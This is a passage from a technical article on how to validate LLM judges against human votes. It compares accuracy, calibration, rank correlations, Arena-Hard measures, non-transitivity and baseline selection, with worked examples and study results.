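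The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed 31% worse than those selected using response sets. Response sets are hard to apply to existing data, since Arena's past voters can no longer say which other verdicts they would have accepted.

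Researchers can instead test whether a judge predicts how voters split. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treat each vote as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on an underlying human preference. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the ideal judge gives it a probability of 70%. Maia Polo and colleagues measure the distance between the judge's probabilities and the voters' with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

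KL = Σ p log(p / r)

where p is the share of voters who choose an option, r is the probability the judge gives it, and the sum runs over the options. With a 70–30 split, the divergence is 0 for a judge that says 70–30, 0.02 for one that says 60–40, and 0.78 for one that says 99–1. All three pick the same winner, so accuracy can't tell them apart.

Calibration can be checked with only one vote per battle. Across all battles where the judge gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, voters should choose it about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a judge that predicted the first response's overall win rate for every battle would be well calibrated but useless for telling better responses from worse ones.

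A judge that returns only one verdict can't represent voters who disagree well. If it picked each response as often as people do, then q would equal h, and with h = 0.7 its expected agreement with a voter would fall from 70% to 58%. Several judges can't easily replace several people either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines panels of models on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. People disagree systematically there, but the panels don't reproduce the pattern because the models tend to make the same errors.

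### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

A judge's errors lower its accuracy less if they fall on battles where people also disagree. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people and judges struggle with the same items. The study used 1,600 SummEval summaries, each rated by eight people from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

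Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing, separately to the human and the model ratings. It predicts a rating from four things:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold for the next score

Here P(c) is the probability of score c. A harsh rater's low scores therefore don't count as evidence of a bad summary. For each summary and criterion, the researchers then measured the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings, which they call residual hardness. If it is large, the ratings varied in ways that the raters' usual severity doesn't explain.

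People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all on which were hard to rate (0.09). With only the three expert annotators and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. Weak judges and careless crowdworkers therefore don't fully explain the low agreement on hardness.

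The mismatch between what was hard for models and what was hard for people was largest on consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues classed an item as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group. On consistency, 74.7% of items were hard for the models and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the models and 57.3% for people. Checking facts against a source may be difficult for small models, while people may apply more varied standards to how well a text is organised.

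These results don't directly show where judges make mistakes, because residual hardness measures scatter within each group, not disagreement between models and people, and models can all give the same wrong score. The scatter may also come from a poor fit of the Rasch model, and the study covers only one dataset, one prompt and no large commercial judges. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a judge will be reliable wherever people are.

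About 23% of the items were easy for people but hard for the models. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which items these were from features such as length, wording and the number of digits in a summary. Given one such item and one other, their predictor identified which was which 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who used it to decide which summaries to send to people would therefore miss many that need human review.

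## Comparing the judge's ranking with the human ranking

Disagreement among voters limits how many individual votes a judge can match, but it matters much less for a ranking. If 60% of voters prefer one system to another, the other 40% don't change which system ranks higher, provided there are enough votes. A judge's ranking can therefore match the human ranking perfectly even though its pairwise accuracy can't get near 100%.

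### From verdicts to a ranking

To turn verdicts into a ranking, researchers restore the systems' names to the battles, group the verdicts by pair of systems, and calculate each system's win rate within each pair. These win rates form a matrix. For PPE's 20 systems, Frick and colleagues build one matrix from each judge's verdicts and another from the human votes on the same battles.

Suppose a judge decides 20 battles between each pair of five systems, A to E, with these invented results. Each row shows how often that system beat each of the others.

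| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 50% | 0.00 |
| B | 70% | – | 60% | 75% | 85% | 72.5% | 0.81 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 70% | 75% | 61.25% | 0.39 |
| D | 40% | 25% | 30% | – | 60% | 38.75% | −0.39 |
| E | 30% | 15% | 25% | 40% | – | 27.5% | −0.81 |

The strengths in the last column come from the Bradley–Terry model. It is convenient here to write the model with logarithmic strengths, so that sᵢ is the logarithm of the πᵢ used earlier:

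P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

A program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the average can be set to zero. In the example, the fitted model predicts that B beats C 60% of the time, A 69%, D 77% and E 84%. The actual figures are 60%, 70%, 75% and 85%.

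Sorting by average win rate would give the same order here, because every system fought every other equally often. Real data are rarely so even, and a system that has mostly met weak opponents will have a win rate that overstates its strength. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the opponents' strength. Han and Kim also added half an imaginary win in each direction for every pair that had battles. Without an addition like this, a system that won all its battles would have no finite best-fitting strength.

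The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were reliable only when the systems had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more reliable when the numbers were uneven. A new system with few battles can look stronger than it is after some lucky wins, so it helps that LMArena's ranking package calculates a confidence interval for every score.

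### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose the human votes rank the five systems A, B, C, D, E. The judge's strengths give the order B, C, A, D, E. Spearman's rho compares each system's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between system i's ranks and n is the number of systems. A drops two places, B and C each rise one, and D and E stay where they are. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

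Kendall's tau looks at pairs of systems instead. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Five systems form ten pairs. The judge reverses two of them, A–B and A–C, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

A second judge ranks the systems B, A, C, E, D. It also reverses two pairs, so its tau is again 0.60, but its rho is 0.80 because no system moves more than one place. Rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. Deutsch and colleagues note that ties are very rare in rankings of systems, so how a version of tau treats them seldom matters here.

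### Counting reversed pairs

Without ties, tau has a simple interpretation. If p is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, then τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so

p = (τ + 1) / 2

Han and Kim's nine systems form 36 pairs, and their judges' values of tau translate as follows:

| Tau | Reversed pairs, of 36 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.889 | 2 | 94% |
| 0.667 | 6 | 83% |
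| 0.167 | 15 | 58% |

The two judges with a tau of 0.889 both had a rho of 0.967, which implies that the squared rank differences add up to 4, so each judge must have swapped two separate pairs of neighbouring systems. If one system had moved two places, the sum would have been 6 and rho would have been 0.95.

Machine-translation researchers have long used the share of correctly ordered pairs, which they call system-level pairwise accuracy. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, applied it to 4,380 translation systems with 2.3 million human judgements. They argued that people mostly use an automatic metric to choose between two systems, so the best metric is the one that most often picks the same system as human judges. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, used the same measure to test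 LLM judges of translations.

Most readers will find the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the wrong order easier to use than a correlation. A developer can learn more from "wrong about one pair in six" than from "a tau of 0.667", which can sound either impressive or mediocre. This share is different from pairwise accuracy on single battles, where each item is one vote rather than one pair of systems.

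### Correlations that look too good

Systems that differ widely in quality are easy for a judge to rank. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) report that the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores for 22 English–German translation systems. The correlation fell to −0.01 when they removed two outlying systems, so it had come almost entirely from the gap between those two and the rest.

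These were Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves and are very sensitive to outliers. Rank correlations are less sensitive, because a terrible system can't rank lower than last, but much weaker systems can still inflate them. Suppose a judge orders seven similar systems at random and correctly puts three much weaker ones at the bottom, in the right order. Of the 45 pairs, the 24 that involve a weak system are all correct, and on average half of the other 21 are too. The expected tau is 0.53, even though the judge ordered the seven systems a developer is likely to care about at random.

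Chance strongly affects the correlation when there are few systems. A random guess puts four systems in the right order once in 24 attempts on average. Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the German–English systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1. Even with nine systems, the tau of a random ordering has a standard deviation of 0.27, so guessing could easily have produced the 0.167 of Han and Kim's weakest judge.

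Han and Kim also simulated judges with the same tie rates and accuracy as the real ones, but with errors placed at random. Every real judge's tau fell inside the 95% range of its simulated version. The real judges' errors may still have favoured particular systems, because a correlation over nine systems can't show whether they did.

A plain correlation also treats both rankings as exact. Arena now publishes a rank spread for each system, which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. For example, if three systems score 1,450, 1,445 and 1,430, each plus or minus 5, either of the first two could be first, but the third can only be third. The votes don't settle the order of the first two, yet rho and tau are lower for a judge that swaps them than for one that happens to match the published order.

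Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy as a remedy. For each pair of systems they calculate two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric's. A value near 0 means confidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 means confidence that the second is, and 0.5 means that the data can't tell. The score for the pair is

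1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

and the final measure is the average over all pairs. If people clearly prefer the first system (p = 0.01) and the metric leans slightly the same way (0.45), it scores 0.56. If it leans slightly the other way (0.55), it scores 0.46. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give these two nearly identical results 1 and 0.

Soft pairwise accuracy also takes more distinct values than ordinary pairwise accuracy, so it produces fewer ties. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 metrics on 14 English–German translation systems and found only 11 different values of pairwise accuracy, including a five-way tie, but 21 different values of the soft version. WMT, the annual machine-translation conference, adopted soft pairwise accuracy as its official system-level measure in 2024. The same calculation would work for an LLM judge, with verdicts in place of scores.

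Even with precise rankings, a correlation can be close to 1 when the judge is wrong about which system is best. If a judge ranks 20 systems perfectly except for swapping the top two, then ρ = 1 − 12/7,980 = 0.998 and τ = 0.989. Swapping the bottom two instead would give the same values, but would not mislead a developer who wanted to know which system is best. Agreement on the top few systems is therefore worth reporting separately.

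Many published correlations compare a judge's verdicts on one set of prompts with human votes on another. Li and colleagues compared one set of Arena-Hard results for 20 systems, with the judge's verdicts unchanged, against two of Arena's leaderboards. Tau was 0.800 (19 reversed pairs out of 190) with the general English leaderboard and 0.874 (12 reversed pairs) with the leaderboard for hard English prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's own.

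The closer leaderboard is arguably the fairer reference, but a researcher who tried several leaderboards and reported only the best match would exaggerate the agreement. If the two rankings come from different prompts, a good match doesn't show that the judge agrees with people about the same answers, because the effects of the judge's errors and of the different prompts might partly cancel out.

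### Arena-Hard's measures

Li and colleagues designed three further measures because they thought that rank correlation ignored both uncertainty and the size of the differences between systems.

Separability is the share of system pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark don't overlap. To get the intervals, Li and colleagues draw 100 bootstrap samples of the judge's results and recalculate every system's score each time.

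Agreement with confidence intervals compares the benchmark with the human leaderboard. A pair of systems scores 1 if the benchmark and the leaderboard both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either doesn't separate them. The measure is the average score over pairs.

The pair rank Brier score uses the probability that one system is worse than the other, estimated from the bootstrap samples:

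Brier score = average of (P̂ − O)²

where P̂ is the estimated probability and O is 1 if the human leaderboard ranks the system lower and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the benchmark gives the correct order a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a probability of 60%. If the order is wrong, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on the same 20 systems:

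| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence intervals | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench's rho is almost as high as the others'. But it separates fewer than a quarter of the pairs, so it would rarely help a developer choose between two similar versions of a model.

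MT-Bench's agreement is higher than its separability. This would be impossible if agreement were averaged over all pairs, because every pair MT-Bench can't separate scores 0. Li and colleagues presumably averaged only over the pairs that the human leaderboard separates. *Arena Learning* (2024), which compares a simulated arena run by a judge with Chatbot Arena, defines the measure that way.

A judge can have high separability and still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer response would separate systems very well if their typical lengths differed, and resampling its verdicts would repeat the same mistake. The Brier score has a different weakness, which is that probabilities near 50% limit the penalty for wrong predictions. A benchmark that gave a probability of 50% for every pair of systems would score 0.25 without any information about them. This may be why MT-Bench has a better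 Brier score than AlpacaEval despite separating far fewer pairs.

Reporting several measures together can expose mistakes. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arena-Hard's rho with Chatbot Arena was only 0.187 on ten strong systems, while the paper's own benchmark reached 0.915. It also reports 75.5% agreement for Arena-Hard, which means that at least 34 of the 45 pairs were in the right order. With that many correct pairs, rho can't be lower than 0.33. If both figures describe the same two rankings, one of them must be wrong, and the large advantage in rho is not good evidence for the new benchmark.

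### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Every ranking assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the judge prefers C to A, its preferences form a cycle that no ranking can reproduce. If each of these three preferences is 60–40, for example, every system has an average win rate of 50%, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50–50 for every pair. A researcher can't detect this poor fit from the strengths alone, but can by comparing the model's predictions with the win-rate matrix.

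In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such inconsistencies in two judges, using AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of the instructions when it compared three systems of very different quality, and on 8.5% when the three systems were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21–23%, whether or not the systems were similar.

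Most of these cases involved ties rather than full cycles. Xu and colleagues counted any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they also counted a judge as non-transitive if it tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. Without this rule, GPT-4-Turbo's figures fall to 0.2% and 2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to 2% or less.

Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity, since non-transitive cases were more common on instructions where the order of the responses affected the judge's preference. Reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4-Turbo more consistent when the order changed, but the number of non-transitive instructions for the three similar systems rose from 68 to 153.

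Xu and colleagues compared all pairs among 20 systems. When they judged every pair of responses twice in each order, averaging the win rates over instructions removed the cycles between systems. When they judged each pair of responses only once, in random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen.

Smaller inconsistencies remained even with four judgements. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their battles 50–50, and GPT-4o won 68% of its battles against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

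Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not be perfectly transitive either, so a judge that matched the voters exactly could also reproduce their cycles.

### The trouble with a single baseline

These small inconsistencies matter most when a benchmark compares every system with one baseline, as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 55% of direct battles, but A wins 60% of its battles against the baseline while B wins 65%. The benchmark ranks B above A because it never compares them directly. With another baseline, A might come first.

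Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the systems had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the systems the same rank. These figures somewhat understate how stable the rankings are, because a system that moves several places also changes the rank of every system it passes. Some of the movement is probably noise between systems with similar scores.

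In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair of systems, so no baseline is needed. With AlpacaEval's length correction, switching to a round-robin raised Xu and colleagues' tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863 and rho from 0.950 to 0.964. Reversals fell from 17 to 13 out of 190 pairs. Without the correction they fell from 35 to 30, so correcting for length helped much more than switching to a round-robin.

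A round robin also requires many comparisons, since a system added to a leaderboard of 20 must be compared with all 20. Xu and colleagues suggest a smaller tournament in which a new system first meets a random opponent and then the ones closest to its current estimated strength. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the leaderboard's size, to about five for 20 systems, and the rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from the full tournament.

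A poor baseline can cause problems even when the judge is perfectly transitive. If the baseline's answer beats both A's and B's, the prompt doesn't show which of the two is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 baselines with five judges on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The strongest system, o3, beat every other system on about 500 of the prompts, so two thirds of the comparisons against it didn't help rank the others. Very weak baselines had the opposite problem. The most useful baselines ranked in the middle, beating some systems and losing to others.

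Depending on the judge, tau with Arena's human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst. For 22 systems, that means 21 to 35 more of the 231 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. Switching from the worst of the five judges to the best raised tau by 0.18, so the choice of baseline deserves at least as much care as the choice of judge.

Comparing all pairs of models avoided the risk of choosing a bad baseline, but it matched the human ranking only slightly better than a typical baseline did. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.32 with o3 as the baseline, 0.48 for the average baseline and 0.495 for all pairs, which took about ten times as many comparisons as a single baseline. Comparing all pairs had a clearer advantage when there were fewer prompts.

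Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure a baseline's informativeness as the share of cases in which two systems get different verdicts against it on the same prompt. This share ranged from 45% with o3 as the baseline to 61% with o3 Mini. A benchmark needs about 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system is better on 55% of them. That requires roughly 1,000 prompts in total with the best baseline and 1,400 with the worst, so even Arena-Hard's 750 are too few for such close systems.

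A pilot with ten prompts and at least three systems was usually enough to identify the bad baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all the pairs when there are only three systems, since this requires no more comparisons than testing each system against an outside baseline. A developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly, using the old version as the baseline.

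## When moderate accuracy gives a correct ranking

An LLM judge that matches the human vote in only two out of three battles can still rank systems almost exactly as the voters do if its errors cancel out.

Let w be the share of battles that system X wins against system Y according to the voters, and let a be the judge's accuracy. Assume for now that the judge is as likely to match a vote for X as a vote for Y. It then picks X in two situations: when the voter chose X and the judge agrees, and when the voter chose Y and the judge disagrees. So

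judge's win rate for X = aw + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2)

If voters prefer X in 60% of battles and the judge's accuracy a is 0.67, the judge's win rate for X is 0.402 + 0.132 = 53.4%. X's lead over an even score shrinks from 10 points to 3.4, but X stays ahead. Every other pair's lead shrinks by the same factor, so with enough battles the judge ranks all the systems correctly, as it would at any accuracy above 50%.

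However, a smaller lead takes more battles to detect. A developer needs about 580 of this judge's verdicts for a 95% chance of putting X ahead, compared with about 65 human votes.

Collecting more verdicts does not correct bias. Suppose the judge also switches its verdict from X to Y in 4 battles out of 100, perhaps because Y writes longer answers. X's win rate falls to 49.4%, so Y ranks first. Accuracy falls only from 67% to 65%, because about a quarter of the switched verdicts were already wrong.

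The order reverses when the bias against the better system exceeds (2a − 1)(w − 1/2). For this judge, the threshold is 6.8 points if voters prefer the better system 70% of the time, but only 0.7 points if they prefer it 52% of the time.

### The worst case

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that accuracy alone guarantees very little about a ranking. Each system has a true score, such as the share of battles it wins or of questions it answers correctly. If a judge agrees with the true result at a rate r, its errors can raise or lower a system's score by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case, they lower the better system's score and raise the other's, so only systems whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r) are certain to be ranked correctly.

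GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 85% of the time on MT-Bench, excluding ties. At that level of agreement, a correct ranking is guaranteed only if two systems differ by at least 30 points. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on every system.

If a lenient judge adds five points to every system's score, the ranking stays the same. Bias can change the ranking only if it differs between systems. Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which a judge scores systems that are strictly better than itself, and its bias completely reverses their ranking.

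For example, suppose a judge uses its own answers to 100 true-or-false questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Systems A and B both get those 80 questions right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But the judge gives credit only for wrong answers on those 20, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85.

Real systems overlap less neatly. Dorner and colleagues scored ten leading models on the MMLU exam using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Llama's own accuracy was 79%, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed.

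### Judges that follow the majority

The 53.4% calculation assumes that every vote is correct and every mismatch is the judge's error. But a judge may disagree with a vote because that voter was in the minority. In that case, the judge's verdicts can vary less than individual votes, and X's lead can be larger under the judge than in the votes.

Let h again be the chance that a random voter picks the majority preference, and q the chance that the judge does. If most people prefer X's response in a share m of the battles, then

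voters' win rate for X = 1/2 + (2h − 1)(m − 1/2)

judge's win rate for X = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(m − 1/2)

With h = 0.7, a human win rate of 60% means that most people prefer X's response in 75% of the battles. The win rate is lower than 75% because individual voters sometimes disagree with the majority. To match 67% of these votes, a judge must pick the majority preference 92.5% of the time, which gives X a win rate of 71%.

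| | Win rate for X | Battles needed for a 95% chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 60% | 65 |
| Judge with 67% accuracy and random errors | 53.4% | 580 |
| Judge with 67% accuracy that follows the majority | 71% | 13 |

The judge with random errors needs about 45 times as many verdicts as the majority-following judge, even though their accuracy is the same. A 4-point bias reverses the order for the judge with random errors, but only lowers the majority-following judge's win rate for X to 67%.

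Accuracy therefore has to be read alongside the rate A at which two voters agree with each other. Combining the formulas gives

judge's lead for X / voters' lead for X = (2a − 1) / (2A − 1)

If voters always agreed (A = 1), the ratio for this judge would be 0.34, as in the first calculation. With h = 0.7, two voters agree 58% of the time, and the ratio is 2.1. So a judge widens the gap between two systems if it agrees with a voter more often than a second voter would. This assumes that voters split in the same proportion in every battle and that the judge's errors don't depend on which system wrote the response.

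### Close pairs and distant pairs

How much an error harms the ranking also depends on how far apart the two systems are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* isolates this effect with simulated judges that all pick the human winner in exactly 60% of comparisons. Some judges spread their errors evenly across all pairs, while others make more of them on pairs that are far apart. The ranking gets worse as more of the errors fall on distant pairs, even though pairwise accuracy stays at 60%.

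Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge's errors distort the scores less when the two items are close in strength. Either item is then about equally likely to win, so errors go both ways and average out. When one item is much stronger, an error nearly always gives its win to the weaker item, which pulls their scores together. Reversing one verdict changes the result's log-probability by exactly the difference between the two strengths, which is close to zero for close pairs.

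The real judges in the study ranked school texts and student essays. On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the order was swapped, and in 9% of the closest pairs. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

Across six judges and two sets of texts, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. These correlations come from only twelve data points, and the researchers used these texts instead of chatbot data, which lack a reliable quality score for each response. In their simulations, the effect also shrank as the judges' accuracy rose.

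Errors on close pairs matter little only if the goal is a good correlation over a wide range of systems. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a chatbot has only a close pair to rank. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such cases with 18 systems and 12 judges. They recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs with no clear winner in the human votes.

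Nearly all the judges did much worse on the close pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 for systems around 40 rating points apart, so about one more pair in every eight was ranked in the wrong order. A 40-point difference means voters prefer the better system about 56% of the time. A judge with 67% accuracy and random errors would prefer it only 52% of the time, so a bias of 2 percentage points toward the weaker system would be enough to reverse the order.

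### Accuracy and ranking quality in benchmarks

PPE is useful for comparing pairwise accuracy with rank correlation because Frick and colleagues calculated both from the same battles between 20 systems. Its judges are models from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the relation between the two measures still matters. The number of reversed pairs can be calculated from Kendall's tau.

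| Judge | Accuracy | Spearman's rho | Reversed pairs, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 0.967 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard prompt | 65.7% | 0.970 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 0.853 | 27 |
| Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model | 62.0% | 0.653 | 46 |
| Longer response always wins | 59.8% | 0.335 | 67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 56.6% | 0.955 | 15 |

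Gemini and Claude with the AlpacaEval prompt have almost the same accuracy, but Claude reverses three times as many pairs. This may be partly because Claude favors longer responses. In battles where voters chose the shorter response, Gemini matched 60% of the votes and Claude 45%.

The Skywork model has the lowest accuracy in PPE, 56.6%, but produces one of the best rankings of systems. Random errors can't explain this. At that accuracy, they would turn a human win rate of 60% into 51.3%. The margin of error on a system's roughly 1,600 battles is about 2.5 points, so many systems would have been ranked wrongly. If the model instead follows the majority and two voters agree 58% of the time, the 60% becomes about 58%, which is much easier to distinguish from 50%.

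High accuracy still predicted a good ranking in PPE, where every judge above 66% had a rho of at least 0.93. Among judges below 63%, rho ranged from 0.335 to 0.955, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a judge could rank systems.

Gao and colleagues found a similar divergence in AlpacaFarm's human votes, which cover 22 systems. They ranked their judges once by accuracy on single battles and once by how well each reproduced the human ranking of the systems. The two lists differed substantially, although both used the same battles. The list based on system rankings was much closer to one they had made using Arena's leaderboard and different prompts and systems. Evidence from another ranking task is therefore a better guide to choosing a judge for ranking systems than a high score on single verdicts.

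Even then, the accuracy of the ranking can depend on the prompts. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the rank correlation with Arena was 0.84 on Arena-Hard's prompts but below 0.5 on AlpacaEval's. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it was above 0.9 on both.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It tested 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten LLMs with four judging prompts each. Three of the judging prompts asked for a score for a single response, and the fourth asked for a comparison with a baseline system's response. The judges evaluated 63 systems' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, producing about 1.5 million scores, and *JuStRank* compared the resulting rankings with Arena's.

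The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B using a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", reached a tau of 0.83, which means it put about one pair in twelve in the wrong order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. The choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of LLM.

Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. This is weaker evidence than PPE or AlpacaFarm provides that accuracy and ranking ability can diverge, because RewardBench uses different responses and slightly different prompts for the judges. Some RewardBench scores may also be inflated because developers of reward models aim for high scores on it.

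Gera and colleagues also compared win rates for 968 pairs of systems and found that some judges gave the stronger system a much larger lead than voters did. Where voters preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and offer two explanations, but it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right. Voters may have different tastes, which brings their win rates closer to 50%, while the judge consistently follows the majority. Or the judge may recognise strong systems by some surface feature and favour them too consistently.

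A judge's bias toward a system is the difference between the system's win rate according to the judge and its win rate according to the voters, after allowing for the judge's decisiveness. Most judges greatly overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated an older version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

Judges whose bias varied more between systems produced worse rankings (a correlation of −0.56 with tau), and more decisive judges produced better ones (0.55). The formulas predict both results, since reversing the order of two systems takes more bias when the gap between them is wider. But the 48 judges are mostly the same ten LLMs with different prompts. The human votes also came from different requests than the judges' decisions did, so some of the measured bias may be a difference between the two sets of requests.

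### Five judges on 4,000 battles

By 2026, researchers had often observed that judges can disagree with people on many individual battles and still rank systems similarly. Han and Kim set out to test this with newer judges, and registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They expected the median kappa across judges to be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

The study used battles from Arena's 140k release. Systems were added in order of how many battles each had, until there were enough well-covered pairs to draw 5,000 battles from. This gave nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. The study used 1,000 battles to check its program and 4,000 for the results. Unlike in JuStRank, people and judges assessed the same responses.

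The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. In the table below, a result on a pair of systems is significant if the win rate differs from 50% by more than its margin of error. The last three columns cover only the 23 pairs on which the human votes gave a significant result.

| | Kappa | Tau | Significant results that match the voters' | Pairs settled with 25 battles | Pairs not settled with up to 100 |
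|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 | 3 | 16 |
| Majority of the five judges | 0.27 | 0.778 | 20 of 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Human votes | | | | 15 | 0 |

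The median kappa was low, as expected, at 0.22. But the median tau was only 0.667, so the hypothesis that rankings stay stable failed. Leaving out Luna raised the median tau to 0.778, still short of 0.8. Results were similar for English and other languages.

Han and Kim registered a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing the results for the three Claude models. Their stated reason is that they didn't open another hosting account. The hypothesis would have failed even with the sixth judge, because a perfect tau of 1 would still have left the median at 0.778.

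A judge with a low kappa can still be moderately accurate. If votes split about evenly between left and right, the kappas and tie rates imply that Flash-Lite and Haiku matched the voter in about 70% of the battles in which they picked a side. The figure is about 63–64% for Sonnet and Opus, and 54% for Luna. Two of the five judges were therefore right about as often as the judge in the opening calculation, or slightly more often, and both ranked the systems well.

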